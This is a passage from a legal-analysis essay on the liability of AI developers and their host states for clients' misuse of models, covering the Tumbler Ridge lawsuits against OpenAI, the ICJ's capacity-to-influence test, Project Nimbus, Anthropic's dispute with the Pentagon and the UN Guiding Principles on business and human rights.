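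OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. In September it argued that courts in British Columbia should hear them, because the witnesses and records are there and the disputes involve local policing, schools and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In a motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it also denies having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", the kind of duty recognised in *Tarasoff*. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

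On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the conversations secret and allowed only narrow redactions, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). The unredacted text of OpenAI's motion became public four days later. As of 8 December, whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty was still open.

The plaintiffs hardly need imputed knowledge for the first account, because OpenAI's reviewers had assessed it. They can argue that careful reviewers would have recognised the danger, much as a diligent operator draws the obvious conclusion from facts it has. The second account is harder for them, because the reviewers had apparently never connected it to her. The plaintiffs would have to argue that OpenAI should have found it, which means imputing knowledge of the facts as well as of the danger.

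OpenAI is also defending a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned. This is harder to say of Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had considered a referral to the police.

D's position in month 9 is worse than OpenAI's because D is still serving the intelligence unit when the strikes take place. OpenAI closed the first account months before the shooting, so the complaint about that account is mainly that OpenAI failed to warn anyone. D's position is better in that D must judge whether an army is selecting lawful or unlawful targets, whereas a school shooting is always a crime.

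### The incentive not to look

OpenAI's monitoring produced some of the most important evidence against it. If the company had never scanned the conversations, lawyers would have had no flag to examine, and no decision about whether to contact the police. Critics of this kind of liability conclude that it rewards developers for not monitoring.

Two American rulings in the 1990s gave online services a reason not to review the content they carried. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an online service that did not review the publications it carried, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had no reason to know about. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy removed offensive messages. Congress rejected the Prodigy ruling a year later in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, so that companies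 could moderate content without becoming liable as publishers.

AI developers have a comparable choice today. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data storage for its most capable models in June 2026, and that by August OpenAI was testing a way to monitor clients without it. OpenAI says it wants to protect clients' privacy, which is a convincing reason when the client is a hospital. A developer that mainly feared lawsuits could adopt the same contract and give the same reason. But Anthropic's decision counts against the critics' prediction, because it chose to keep more evidence of misuse even though some clients had wanted it to keep none.

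The rule on wilful blindness only partly answers the objection. It would cover a manager at D who, after the press report, told analysts to stop opening the ministry's flags. A developer that had offered zero retention to all its clients for years would probably fall outside the rule, because it was not avoiding a particular suspicion.

Negligence is a better test, because a court can ask whether a careful developer would have looked. A developer could not then rely on ignorance that resulted from its own carelessness. But a strict standard could make developers read far more of their clients' private messages. In the base-rate example, reviewers who opened every flagged request would read about 50,000 innocent ones to find 95 violations.

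Lawmakers can also protect voluntary monitoring. Under the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its protection from liability merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with care, though it can lose that protection if it finds illegal content and leaves it in place. A similar rule for AI could protect D if it monitored the ministry's account and reasonably dismissed a flag as false, but not if its managers understood what the intelligence unit was doing and kept the account open.

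A duty to report would not by itself remove the incentive to avoid monitoring. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material but does not require them to search for it. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to tell the authorities when they become aware of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Under either law, a company that does not monitor its service will rarely have anything to report.

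The objection is most persuasive against complicity rules, because they depend on what the developer actually knew. Under those rules, D takes a greater legal risk by reading a flag and keeping the account open than by leaving the flag unread, unless it is deliberately avoiding the truth. Treating every unread flag as knowledge would remove the advantage of not reading, but at the error rates in the example, D could then become an accomplice because of flags that are wrong more than 99 per cent of the time.

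## Capacity to influence the client

A state may know about misuse but be unable to stop it. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent genocide at Srebrenica. The court said that a state must do more to prevent genocide if it has more "capacity to influence effectively" the people who are committing it or are likely to. A company, however, may have no duty to try to stop misuse, even if it could do so easily.

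### The ICJ's test

Bastaki, in *The “Capacity to Influence”, State Responsibility, and the Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, quotes the factors that the judges named:

- how far the state is from the events
- how strong its political links, and "links of all other kinds", are with the main actors
- what international law allows it to do, since a state may act only within those limits

The judges introduced these factors with "among other things", so the list is not complete. According to the scholar William Schabas, the debates that preceded the Genocide Convention gave no indication of the duty's scope, so the test is largely the judges' own work.

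Influence is much less than control, which Bosnia had failed to prove. The ICJ relied instead on Belgrade's close links with the Bosnian Serb leaders, which had weakened only somewhat by July 1995. Belgrade was also paying the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers. In April 1993, the ICJ had ordered Yugoslavia to restrain groups under its "control, direction or influence". The judges read "influence" as covering people with close links to Belgrade, even if their acts did not count as Belgrade's own.

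Bastaki argues that trade and finance count as means of influence, as well as arms, because the judgment requires a state to act if it can help to restrain genocide "in any degree". One example is the Japanese trading company Itochu, which suspended its cooperation with the Israeli defence contractor Elbit in 2024, although that cooperation was meant to equip Japan's forces, not Israel's. The argument fits the judgment's wording, but the facts of the case support it less well. The ICJ found that no other party to the convention had influence like Serbia's, so it did not have to decide what a state with ordinary commercial links must do.

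The test applies directly only if State M is using Developer D's model to prepare or commit genocide. It applies to the strikes in the example contract only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close if, as the ICRC holds, states must use their influence over the parties to a war.

### Trying, succeeding and paying

Belgrade said it had been powerless to prevent the massacre. The ICJ thought this hardly matched Belgrade's known influence, and held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide if it had means that might have helped and manifestly did not use them. A claimant need not prove that the state could definitely have stopped the genocide. The word "manifestly" probably protects a government that made a serious but imperfect effort.

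A state therefore cannot excuse inaction by saying that its efforts alone would have failed. The judges pointed out that several states might succeed together where one would not. Suppose State M can buy a suitable model from developers in three countries. Each government can truthfully say that State M would turn to the other two. If that were a defence, all three could let the sales continue, even though together they could stop them.

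To decide on compensation, the ICJ asked instead whether the genocide would have happened even if Serbia had used every means it had. The court could not conclude with enough certainty that Serbia would have prevented the genocide, so it awarded no money, only the declaration of breach that Bosnia had suggested as satisfaction.

A state can thus breach the duty by failing to take a step that *might* have helped, but victims receive compensation only if that step *would* have helped. This is hard to prove because prevention usually works by changing other people's decisions. The ICJ has not always put the burden of proof on the victims. In 2022 it held Uganda liable for damage by other armed groups in Ituri, a Congolese district Uganda had occupied, unless Uganda could show that its own failures had not caused the damage. But an occupying army has far more power over a district than State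 H has over State M, so *Bosnia v. Serbia* is the closer precedent.

D's records could help prove when the intelligence unit produced a list and how heavily it relied on the model, but not what State M would have done after a suspension. If State M could have ranked the same calls with another model by the following week, a claim for compensation would probably fail even though State H had plainly breached its duty.

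### What the factors mean for an AI service

Physical distance matters less for an API than it did in Bosnia. State H may be able to stop the service within minutes from 5,000 kilometres away, while State M's neighbour cannot. The location of the servers and of D's managers is a better indication of a state's power over the service. Distance may still affect what State H can learn about the strikes.

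Political links work much as they did for Serbia. If State H arms State M, trains its officers or protects it at the United Nations, State M has reasons to listen. The phrase "links of all other kinds" is broad enough to include dependence on a model, which varies with how the client uses it. Suspension would seriously disrupt an intelligence unit that has built its whole ranking system around D's model, but would hardly affect an office that uses the model to edit its letters.

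International law also limits what State H may do. State H may generally stop its own companies from supplying State M, but it may not bomb State M's data centre, and breaking into the ministry's computers to delete the model would raise serious questions about State M's sovereignty. If D's contract promises the ministry uninterrupted service, that promise binds D but does not reduce what international law allows State H to do.

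### Levers by delivery mode

In practice, the developer can refuse the client, suspend its access, throttle its use of the model or withhold updates. The host state can require a licence, give the developer an order, impose sanctions or negotiate with the client's government. The table assumes that State H's law gives it the necessary powers.

| Delivery mode | What the developer can do | What the host state can do |
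|---|---|---|
| API | Refuse an account, suspend it at once, throttle it, or withhold newer models | License the service, order a suspension with immediate effect, ban dealings with the ministry, or negotiate while the service is restricted |
| Dedicated cloud | Refuse the sale or withhold new versions; suspend or throttle only if the contract and the cloud company make this possible | The same, but an order may have to go to the cloud company, which may be based elsewhere |
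| Isolated network | Refuse delivery; later, withhold replacement models and technical help | License delivery, order the developer to stop further help, impose sanctions, or negotiate over the next version |
| Downloadable weights | Decline to release them; later, withhold only the next version | License or forbid the release; later, impose sanctions or negotiate |

Throttling is easy to overlook. If the intelligence unit ranks 100,000 calls a day and each call takes one request, a limit of 2,000 requests a day would stretch one day's work to 50 days. The same limit might barely affect the ministry's translators. A state that has to restrain genocide "in any degree" could usefully order the developer to throttle the account while it investigates, but throttling would be a poor substitute for suspension once the evidence was clear.

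Withholding updates puts pressure on a client slowly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a deployed Claude model is static and does not degrade on its own. A client on an isolated network that loses its supplier therefore keeps a working model, which gradually falls behind newer ones. The prospect of falling behind may persuade a ministry that is planning a year ahead, but it will not stop an imminent attack.

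### Can State H count D's control as its own?

Host State H cannot directly switch off developer D's model. If D's ability to do so does not count towards State H's capacity to influence the client, a host state with weak political links to the client could have almost no such capacity.

State H's power over D arguably counts as capacity to influence the client, because the ICJ looked at real power and required states to use all means reasonably available to them. If a minister can order D to close the client's account immediately, closing it is available to State H, much as stopping a shipment of rifles would be. However, the ICJ spoke of links between a state's authorities and the main actors, and D is neither a state authority nor a main actor. Counting power over D might also extend a state's capacity to everything its economy sells abroad, since governments can in principle command most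 companies in their territory.

The wide reach is limited because power alone does not put a state in breach. State H must act only once it knows, or should know, of a serious risk, and it need take only reasonable steps. The better view is therefore that D's control counts towards State H's capacity to the extent that State H can lawfully command it in time. State H cannot acquire more control than D has, so ordering D to shut down a model on State M's isolated network would achieve nothing, even if D tried to comply immediately. No court appears to have decided the point.

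National law can make such an order slow or impossible, but a government can use this as an excuse only within limits. The *Alabama* arbitrators did not accept Britain's inadequate legislation as an excuse. If parliament needs three months to pass the necessary statute, the state cannot order an account closed tomorrow, though it may have been at fault for not legislating sooner. State H would answer for its own failure to give or enforce the order, because counting D's control in this way does not make D's decisions acts of State H.

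This matters even more in the hacking variant. State H can put diplomatic and financial pressure on State M but not on an anonymous gang, so it can influence the gang almost only through D. The duty that applies there is State H's duty concerning its territory, not the duty to prevent genocide. Even so, ordering D to close the account is the most obvious reasonable step.

The capacity test in *Bosnia v. Serbia* binds states, not companies, so a duty on D to restrain State M because it can would be new law. Such a duty has some appeal, since D may be able to act faster and more precisely than any government. But D has no diplomats and no public mandate to judge a foreign war, and it sees only part of the evidence. Existing law does sometimes consider a person's influence. In the Zyklon B case, a British court acquitted a technician who had no say over the supply. His lack of influence was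 a defence to complicity, which is very different from a rule that everyone with influence must use it. The UN Guiding Principles include a separate, non-binding concept of company influence, called leverage.

### Project Nimbus

A developer can be technically able to stop a client but promise not to. Google supplies cloud and machine-learning services to Israel under Project Nimbus, a contract signed before the war in Gaza began in October 2023. The Asser Institute's *[Interview] Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* summarises an investigation of the deal by the news site The Intercept. Internal documents reportedly showed that Google expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software, and that it could not fully monitor Israel or prevent it from using the software to harm Palestinians. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the institute who reviewed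 portions of the agreement, found that Google had limited ability to interrupt the service.

The contract also reportedly obliges Google to obstruct other countries' criminal investigations into Israel's use of the technology. If so, the contract affects what governments can learn as well as what Google can do. Google declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how much of Israel's use it can see and control. The reporting concerns Google's position under the contract and does not establish that Israel used Nimbus for a particular unlawful attack.

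Google's capacity to influence Israel depends on why it could not interrupt the service. If Israel ran the software on machines that Google could not reach, Google would have little practical capacity. If Google could disconnect a client but had promised not to, it would still have the power to do so, but would face a claim for breach of contract. Microsoft, for comparison, disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud and AI services in 2025.

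The contractual limits matter less for the United States, where Google is based. If a serious risk of genocide triggered the US government's duty to prevent it, the government could not simply cite Google's promises as a reason not to act, because it did not make them. A lawful order to suspend the service might also give Google a defence if it were sued for breach of contract, depending on the contract and its governing law. But an order would not enable Google to see which unit uses which service. If Google really cannot see this, US officials would have to choose between suspending a lot of harmless government work and acting on evidence from elsewhere.

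Google also reportedly knew before it accepted these limits that clients might use its cloud services to violate human rights. An internal report warned of this risk and gave Israel's conduct in the West Bank as an example. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks that this knowledge, together with Google's inability to carry out normal checks, could expose the company to liability under national law. National law would have to supply the rule, since the ICJ's test does not bind Google.

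### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a developer tries to keep its influence over a military client. The client was the host state itself, the United States, which is directly responsible for what its armed forces do. Its duty to control them therefore does not depend on the capacity test, but the case is still useful because it shows how much power each side had.

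In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The district court found that Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in mass surveillance. According to the Pentagon official Emil Michael, Anthropic also said in December that the military could call it in real time to request an exception. Michael described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

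On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. The Pentagon formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. In its first ruling on the dispute later that month, the Northern District of California (2026) said the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

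Two courts then reached different results under different laws:

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law on supply-chain risk | A procurement statute concerned with sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 act that covers manipulation by "any person" |
| Main reasoning | The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition | The Pentagon could reasonably treat Anthropic's influence over its models as a security risk, whatever its motives |
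| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 votes to 1 |

The California court also blocked the government-wide ban and the wider ban on contractors. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) left that decision in place. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute, but applied the broader one.

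Both courts considered the company's technical power. The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever, although the court did not find a hidden switch in the models Anthropic had delivered. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make important operations fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

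This would be weak proof that a developer keeps its capacity to influence a client on an isolated network, though lawyers for victims might cite it. The judges decided whether the government could reasonably see a risk under an American procurement law, not whether Anthropic could have prevented an unlawful strike. Influence through training is also imprecise. During the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A developer may be able to train a model to refuse a type of task, but will struggle to train one to help with lawful strikes and refuse unlawful ones when the difference depends on facts the model cannot check.

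The dispute supports the view that a host state can command much of what a developer controls. Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply the Pentagon, and his announcement required the company to continue doing so for up to six months. If a foreign client were committing genocide, a government with such powers could not easily claim that it was unable to control its AI companies. It would need different legal powers to stop a sale, and the California ruling confirms that national constitutions limit how a government may treat a company. But the court objected to punishment for criticism, and an order to stop supplying a client in order to prevent genocide would be much easier to justify.

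Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, thought Congress had meant intentional, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of terms the government disliked. Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a fair concern for any army, but it assumes the uses are lawful, and the two sides had not agreed on who should decide that.

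On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 act stands unless the ruling is overturned.

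### Would another supplier simply step in?

A common objection to any duty based on influence is that refusal changes nothing. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break, according to a news report described in the California court's order. On this view, a suspension moves revenue to another company without making the victims any safer.

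As a defence for State H, the objection conflicts with the ICJ's rule that a state must try even if its efforts alone are unlikely to succeed. That rule suits AI fairly well because the developers of the most capable models are in one or two countries, so a very small number of governments acting together could deny a client most of its alternatives. This reply is weaker when model weights can be downloaded, because a client that already has a good enough model can keep using it without any government's permission.

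Replacement also takes time. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and the day after the formal designation Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. A large organisation has to test a new model, rebuild the software around it and retrain its staff, though an office that only pastes text into a chat window could switch the same afternoon. If D's suspension delayed State M's ranking by three weeks, it might save the people State M planned to attack in those weeks, even if another developer later took over the account.

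The objection has more force against compensation claims, because the claimant must show that the suspension would have prevented the harm. It also has some force as a policy argument against putting the whole burden on one company. A careful developer might lose the contract to a careless one, leaving the client with fewer safeguards. Henderson saw a related danger that, under the majority's ruling, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. This is a reason for governments to impose the same duties on all suppliers, since a developer has less to lose by refusing if it knows its competitors must refuse too.

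### Will suppliers design their control away?

If a duty depends on what a supplier can do, the supplier can reduce the duty by making itself less able to act. A developer could put its models on isolated networks, sign contracts that forbid suspension, or release the weights. A cautious developer that kept the ability to suspend a client's access would then have a greater duty than one that gave it up.

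Part of the reply is that D and State H have complete power over the release until D hands over the weights, and they can judge that decision by what they knew then. Suppose State M asks for the weights in month 7, after the press report, because it worries that D might suspend its account. If State H approves the transfer, it can hardly claim a month later that it has no means of influence left. In the genocide case, it would have given up those means when it already had reason to think it might need them.

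This reply is much weaker if D published the weights for everyone two years before the war. Nobody then knew of a serious risk involving State M, and D may have had good reasons for the release, such as letting universities study the model or hospitals run it without sending patients' data to D. To treat the release as a breach, a court would have to find that D or State H should have foreseen some misuse by someone, which is far vaguer than the serious risk in *Bosnia v. Serbia*.

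Clients also push suppliers to give up control, regardless of the law on prevention. Israel reportedly obtained limits on Google's powers, and the Pentagon treated Anthropic's influence as a threat. The D.C. Circuit's ruling increases that pressure in the United States, because a developer with enough control to stop misuse may look like a security risk for that reason. A capacity test cannot correct this, since it only measures the power a developer still has. A legislature that wants developers to keep a means of stopping misuse would have to require it before delivery and protect developers that comply from exclusion.

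## What human rights standards ask of companies

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* still apply to a developer that gives up its power to stop a client. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, drafted them for the UN, and its Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They are not a treaty and, by their own terms, create no new obligations in international law. Under the principles, states have a "duty" to protect people from abuse by companies, while companies have only a "responsibility" to respect human rights, a standard of conduct that the UN expects of every business, whatever its size and wherever it works.

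That responsibility goes beyond obeying national law, and in an armed conflict it includes respecting the standards of IHL. Developer D could not defend the sale by saying that State H allowed it or that IHL applies mainly to states. But the victims of State M's strikes could not sue D merely for ignoring the Principles. If State H has signed up to the OECD's similar guidelines for multinational companies, the victims could complain to its National Contact Point, a government office that can mediate but cannot award compensation.

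The Principles can also influence binding law. In 2021 a Dutch court used them to interpret Shell's duty of care when it ordered the company to cut its emissions. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024 but accepted that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. The EU has adopted a binding due diligence law that draws on the Principles.

### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved.

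| Relation to the harm | What it means | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own conduct is enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent it, and provide a remedy |
| Contributing | The company's conduct helps or encourages someone else to do the harm | Stop or prevent its own contribution, use its influence to reduce the remaining harm, and help to provide a remedy |
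| Directly linked | Someone else does the harm in connection with the company's product or service, but the company has not contributed | Try to prevent or reduce the harm; it need not provide a remedy |

"Conduct" here includes omissions, so the dispute over whether inaction can be aid, which matters so much under Article 16, largely disappears.

It is harder to tell when a company has contributed to a harm. The fullest UN explanation is advice on banks that the UN human rights office, OHCHR, gave the campaign group BankTrack in 2017. The advice applies to AI developers only by analogy, but the analogy is useful because a bank also sells a general service that clients use for their own ends. A bank contributes if it gives the client an incentive to do harm, for example by recommending cost cuts that make the destruction of local livelihoods much more likely. It can also contribute by making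 the harm easier. For example, a bank that finances a dam and knows, or should know, that the builder may force people from their homes may have contributed to the evictions if it does nothing to make the builder reduce that risk. If it takes reasonable steps and the builder evicts people anyway, the bank is in principle only linked to the harm.

The test therefore concerns the supplier's conduct, not the outcome. OHCHR rejected the view that a bank contributes to every harm connected with its loans, however careful it has been. Trivial or minor effects may not count as contribution.

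A business relationship alone does not establish even a direct link, because the harm must be connected to the service itself. If State M's translators use D's model while another unit selects targets with different software, D is not directly linked to that unit's abuses, even though State M is its client. A link can pass through intermediaries, so D could still be directly linked to abuses if it sold the model through a cloud company or an integrator.

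In the example contract, D has no link to the strikes at the time of signing, when it is providing ordinary API access for translation and logistics. D becomes directly linked once the intelligence unit uses the model to rank civilian calls for unlawful strikes, even if D does not know. If D made no serious checks before selling to an army at war, it may already be contributing, because a company can contribute to harm it did not know about if proper checks would have revealed it.

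Tailored engineering support is much more likely to count as a contribution. An engineer who adjusts the ranking for the intelligence unit makes it more useful for selecting victims, while one who only installs the translation tool does nothing comparable. D should at least have asked what the ranked list was for.

Continued service after month 6 is the hardest case, because D could become a contributor without doing anything new. According to OHCHR, a bank that learns of a continuing abuse linked to its services and fails to take reasonable steps over time "could eventually" become a contributor. OHCHR set no deadline, and D would not become a contributor as soon as the press report appeared. But three months without questioning the ministry would be difficult to defend, because the allegation concerned the selection of people to attack. After the flag in month 9, D should act within days.

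D can thus contribute to harm under the Principles without being legally an accomplice, because it is enough that D should have known about the harm, while criminal complicity generally requires actual knowledge. If D accepts that it contributed, it should help provide a remedy, such as compensation or an apology, in proportion to its share of the responsibility. State M remains responsible for its own share. If D denies contributing, OHCHR does not expect it to provide a remedy unless a court or another binding process requires it to. D should still cooperate in good faith with legitimate proceedings, for instance by preserving the ministry's logs and producing them when a court asks.

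### Leverage

Leverage is a company's ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. It resembles the capacity to influence that the ICJ considers in genocide cases, but applies to companies and to all human rights. The United Nations commentary sets out a sequence for a company that is directly linked to a harm:

1. If the company has leverage, it should use it.
2. If it has too little, it should look for ways to increase it, such as offering the client incentives or training, or acting together with other companies.
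3. If it still cannot prevent or reduce the harm, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing whether leaving would itself harm people's rights.

In month 6, D could ask the ministry for an explanation and make renewal depend on the answer. If the ministry refused to explain, D could approach its cloud partners, other developers or State H's government. It could also suspend the intelligence unit's access but leave the translators connected, since the army might be using translations to warn civilians before an attack.

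A company that contributes to a harm should stop its own contribution as well as consider leaving. For D, that would probably mean cutting off the ranking at once, even if talks with the ministry continued.

A company might spend months "using its leverage" on a client that has no intention of changing. The commentary partly deals with this problem. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company should expect to see change before it decides whether to leave. A company that stays must be able to show its continuing efforts and accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences. This applies even when the client is "crucial", meaning it provides something essential to the business that the company cannot reasonably get elsewhere. Even if D depends heavily on the ministry's fees, that does not automatically make the ministry crucial in this sense.

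According to OHCHR, a company can be involved in an abuse even if it has no leverage, because leverage only affects what the company can do about it. A developer that installs its model on an isolated network therefore has fewer ways to respond to abuse but is still responsible for responding, which reduces the incentive to design systems it can't control. OHCHR also recommended that banks' contracts allow them to withdraw over human rights abuses, because they may otherwise have no legal way to do so. By the same reasoning, Google should have considered the reported limits on its power to interrupt Project Nimbus before it signed the contract.

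The sequence makes little sense for the hackers in the variant of the example. D has no reason to offer a criminal gang training or to negotiate with it over its attacks on hospitals, and closing the gang's account is unlikely to harm anyone's rights.

### Stricter checks in conflict zones

The Principles require human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which a company assesses how it might harm people, acts on what it finds, checks whether its response worked and reports on it. This is broader than corporate risk management, which mainly covers risks to the company. The effort should match the severity of the possible harm, so a company that supplies an army at war should do much more than one that supplies a bakery.

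UN guidance published since 2020 calls the stricter version heightened due diligence. Under it, a company assesses how its business affects people's rights and also studies the conflict, including who is fighting, what each side has done, and whether its product could make the fighting worse. In the example contract, D may have had no reason to doubt the ministry's stated purpose at signing, but it knew it was selling a general-purpose model to a party to a war. Under the stricter standard, it should therefore have asked which units would have access, looked at how State M had chosen targets before, and planned what to do if the use changed. It should then have repeated the assessment whenever the fighting escalated.

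Companies should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a legal compliance issue. D's lawyers should therefore review the ministry's account as seriously as they would a suspected bribe, and the sales team should not make the final decision.

States should also warn companies about the risks of conflict zones and deny public support, such as State H's payment guarantee, to a company that is involved in gross abuses and refuses to cooperate in addressing them. However, according to the 2011 United Nations commentary, human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad. Those who argue that State H must regulate D's foreign sales therefore need another rule, such as Common Article 1.

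### UN human rights bodies on AI

B-Tech is OHCHR's project on technology companies. Its *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) applies the Principles to what happens after a product leaves the company, and calls for companies to influence business partners and others to respect human rights.

Since 2025 UN bodies have applied the same approach to AI. An OHCHR report that year recommended that companies developing AI carry out due diligence throughout a system's life and set up complaint procedures, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *OHCHR report was presented on the application of guiding principles*. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) mainly concerns states and companies that buy narrow AI (systems built for specific tasks), so it is more directly relevant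 to State M than to D. But the group noted that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage, including development.

Another OHCHR report, in June 2026, focused on states. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, OHCHR said states must regulate private companies throughout the AI supply chain, including developers and infrastructure providers. It listed military uses among the high-risk areas and said states should not deploy a system if they cannot effectively reduce its risks.

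In November 2025, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that generative AI could easily be misused without proper checks, UN News reported in *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge* (2025). In September 2026, he called on countries that host AI development to agree on international limits to what the technology may do, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). These reports and speeches carry political weight but do not bind companies, and they do not specify how much a seller of a general-purpose model must find out about a military client.

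The OECD's (2026) *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* gives more practical detail and covers model developers, cloud companies and businesses that use AI. It is voluntary and follows the same three relations to harm. Linis-Dinco, in *Manushya’s Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, objects that when a state uses AI to persecute its opponents, the guidance recommends only that the supplier "consider" what to do. One could make a similar criticism of the UN Principles, under which a company merely linked to an abuse need only consider leaving.

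### What developers' own policies forbid

Developers write their own rules on military use and surveillance, and three of the largest have loosened them since 2024.

By October 2025, OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses. Its policy from that month prohibited using its services to develop, buy or use weapons, and allowed national security and intelligence work only with the company's approval. A government client could therefore get permission that an ordinary client would not need or could not get.

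Anthropic made exceptions for particular clients. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, but that its bans on disinformation campaigns and on designing or using weapons would remain. It later dropped all its limits for the Pentagon except the two at the centre of their dispute.

Google's general principles once ruled out AI for weapons that injure people and for mass surveillance, according to the digital rights group Access Now. Google revised the principles in 2025. They still refer to human rights, due diligence and international law, but EFF, an American digital rights group, says they no longer exclude whole categories of harmful use. EFF also points to conflicting accounts of whether Google's standard usage rules apply to its contract with the Israeli government.

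| Developer | Limits on military use or surveillance | Treatment of government clients | How the limits changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No weapons work (October 2025 policy) | National security work with the company's approval | New general policy |
| Anthropic | No design or use of weapons (June 2024) | Exceptions for selected agencies; two limits left for the Pentagon | Negotiation with clients |
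| Google | No bans on whole categories since 2025 | Disputed for the Israeli government | New general principles |

A company can usually change its general policy on its own, but it may need the client's agreement to change a signed contract. Neither the policy nor the contract alters the company's responsibility under the UN Principles, which cover relationships with state clients as well as private ones. If D's policy allowed the ministry to rank intercepted calls, D would still have to deal with the harm that followed.

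EFF argues that Google and Amazon should restrict services to Israel where there is a credible risk of serious harm, and calls waiting for definitive proof "willful blindness". Legally, the term goes too far, because waiting for proof is not the same as avoiding it. But EFF's argument doesn't depend on the term, because under the Principles companies should address potential as well as actual harm. A credible risk is therefore enough to require some action, though not always suspension.

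### The opinion for Al-Haq Europe and SOMO

Some campaigners argue that suppliers also have binding obligations. In June 2024 Al-Haq Europe, a Palestinian rights organisation, and SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals, published a legal opinion they had commissioned on the war in Gaza. The opinion, *Obligations of Third States and Corporations to Prevent and Punish Genocide* (Pietropaoli 2024), argues that a company or its managers can be complicit in genocide, even if they do not want it to happen, when they know the likely effects of their assistance and that assistance substantially affects the crime. It also calls on states to assess transfers of surveillance and AI technology before allowing them. Access Now later relied on the opinion to argue that technology companies working with the Israeli government risk aiding international crimes. Israel denies committing genocide.

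The opinion is advocacy, and some of its arguments are much stronger than others. Customary criminal law supports the claim that a supplier need not share the perpetrator's aim, although the ICC's rules may be stricter. The opinion is less convincing where it says that a state must stop its aid, or risk complicity, as soon as it is aware of a serious risk of genocide. The ICJ applies that threshold to the duty to prevent genocide, not to complicity.

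Pietropaoli also treats the ICJ's January 2024 order in South Africa's case against Israel as establishing a serious risk. The order did find a "real and imminent risk" to Palestinians' rights under the Genocide Convention. But Joan Donoghue, then the ICJ's president, later explained that the judges had found the right to protection plausible and had not decided whether the claim of genocide was plausible.

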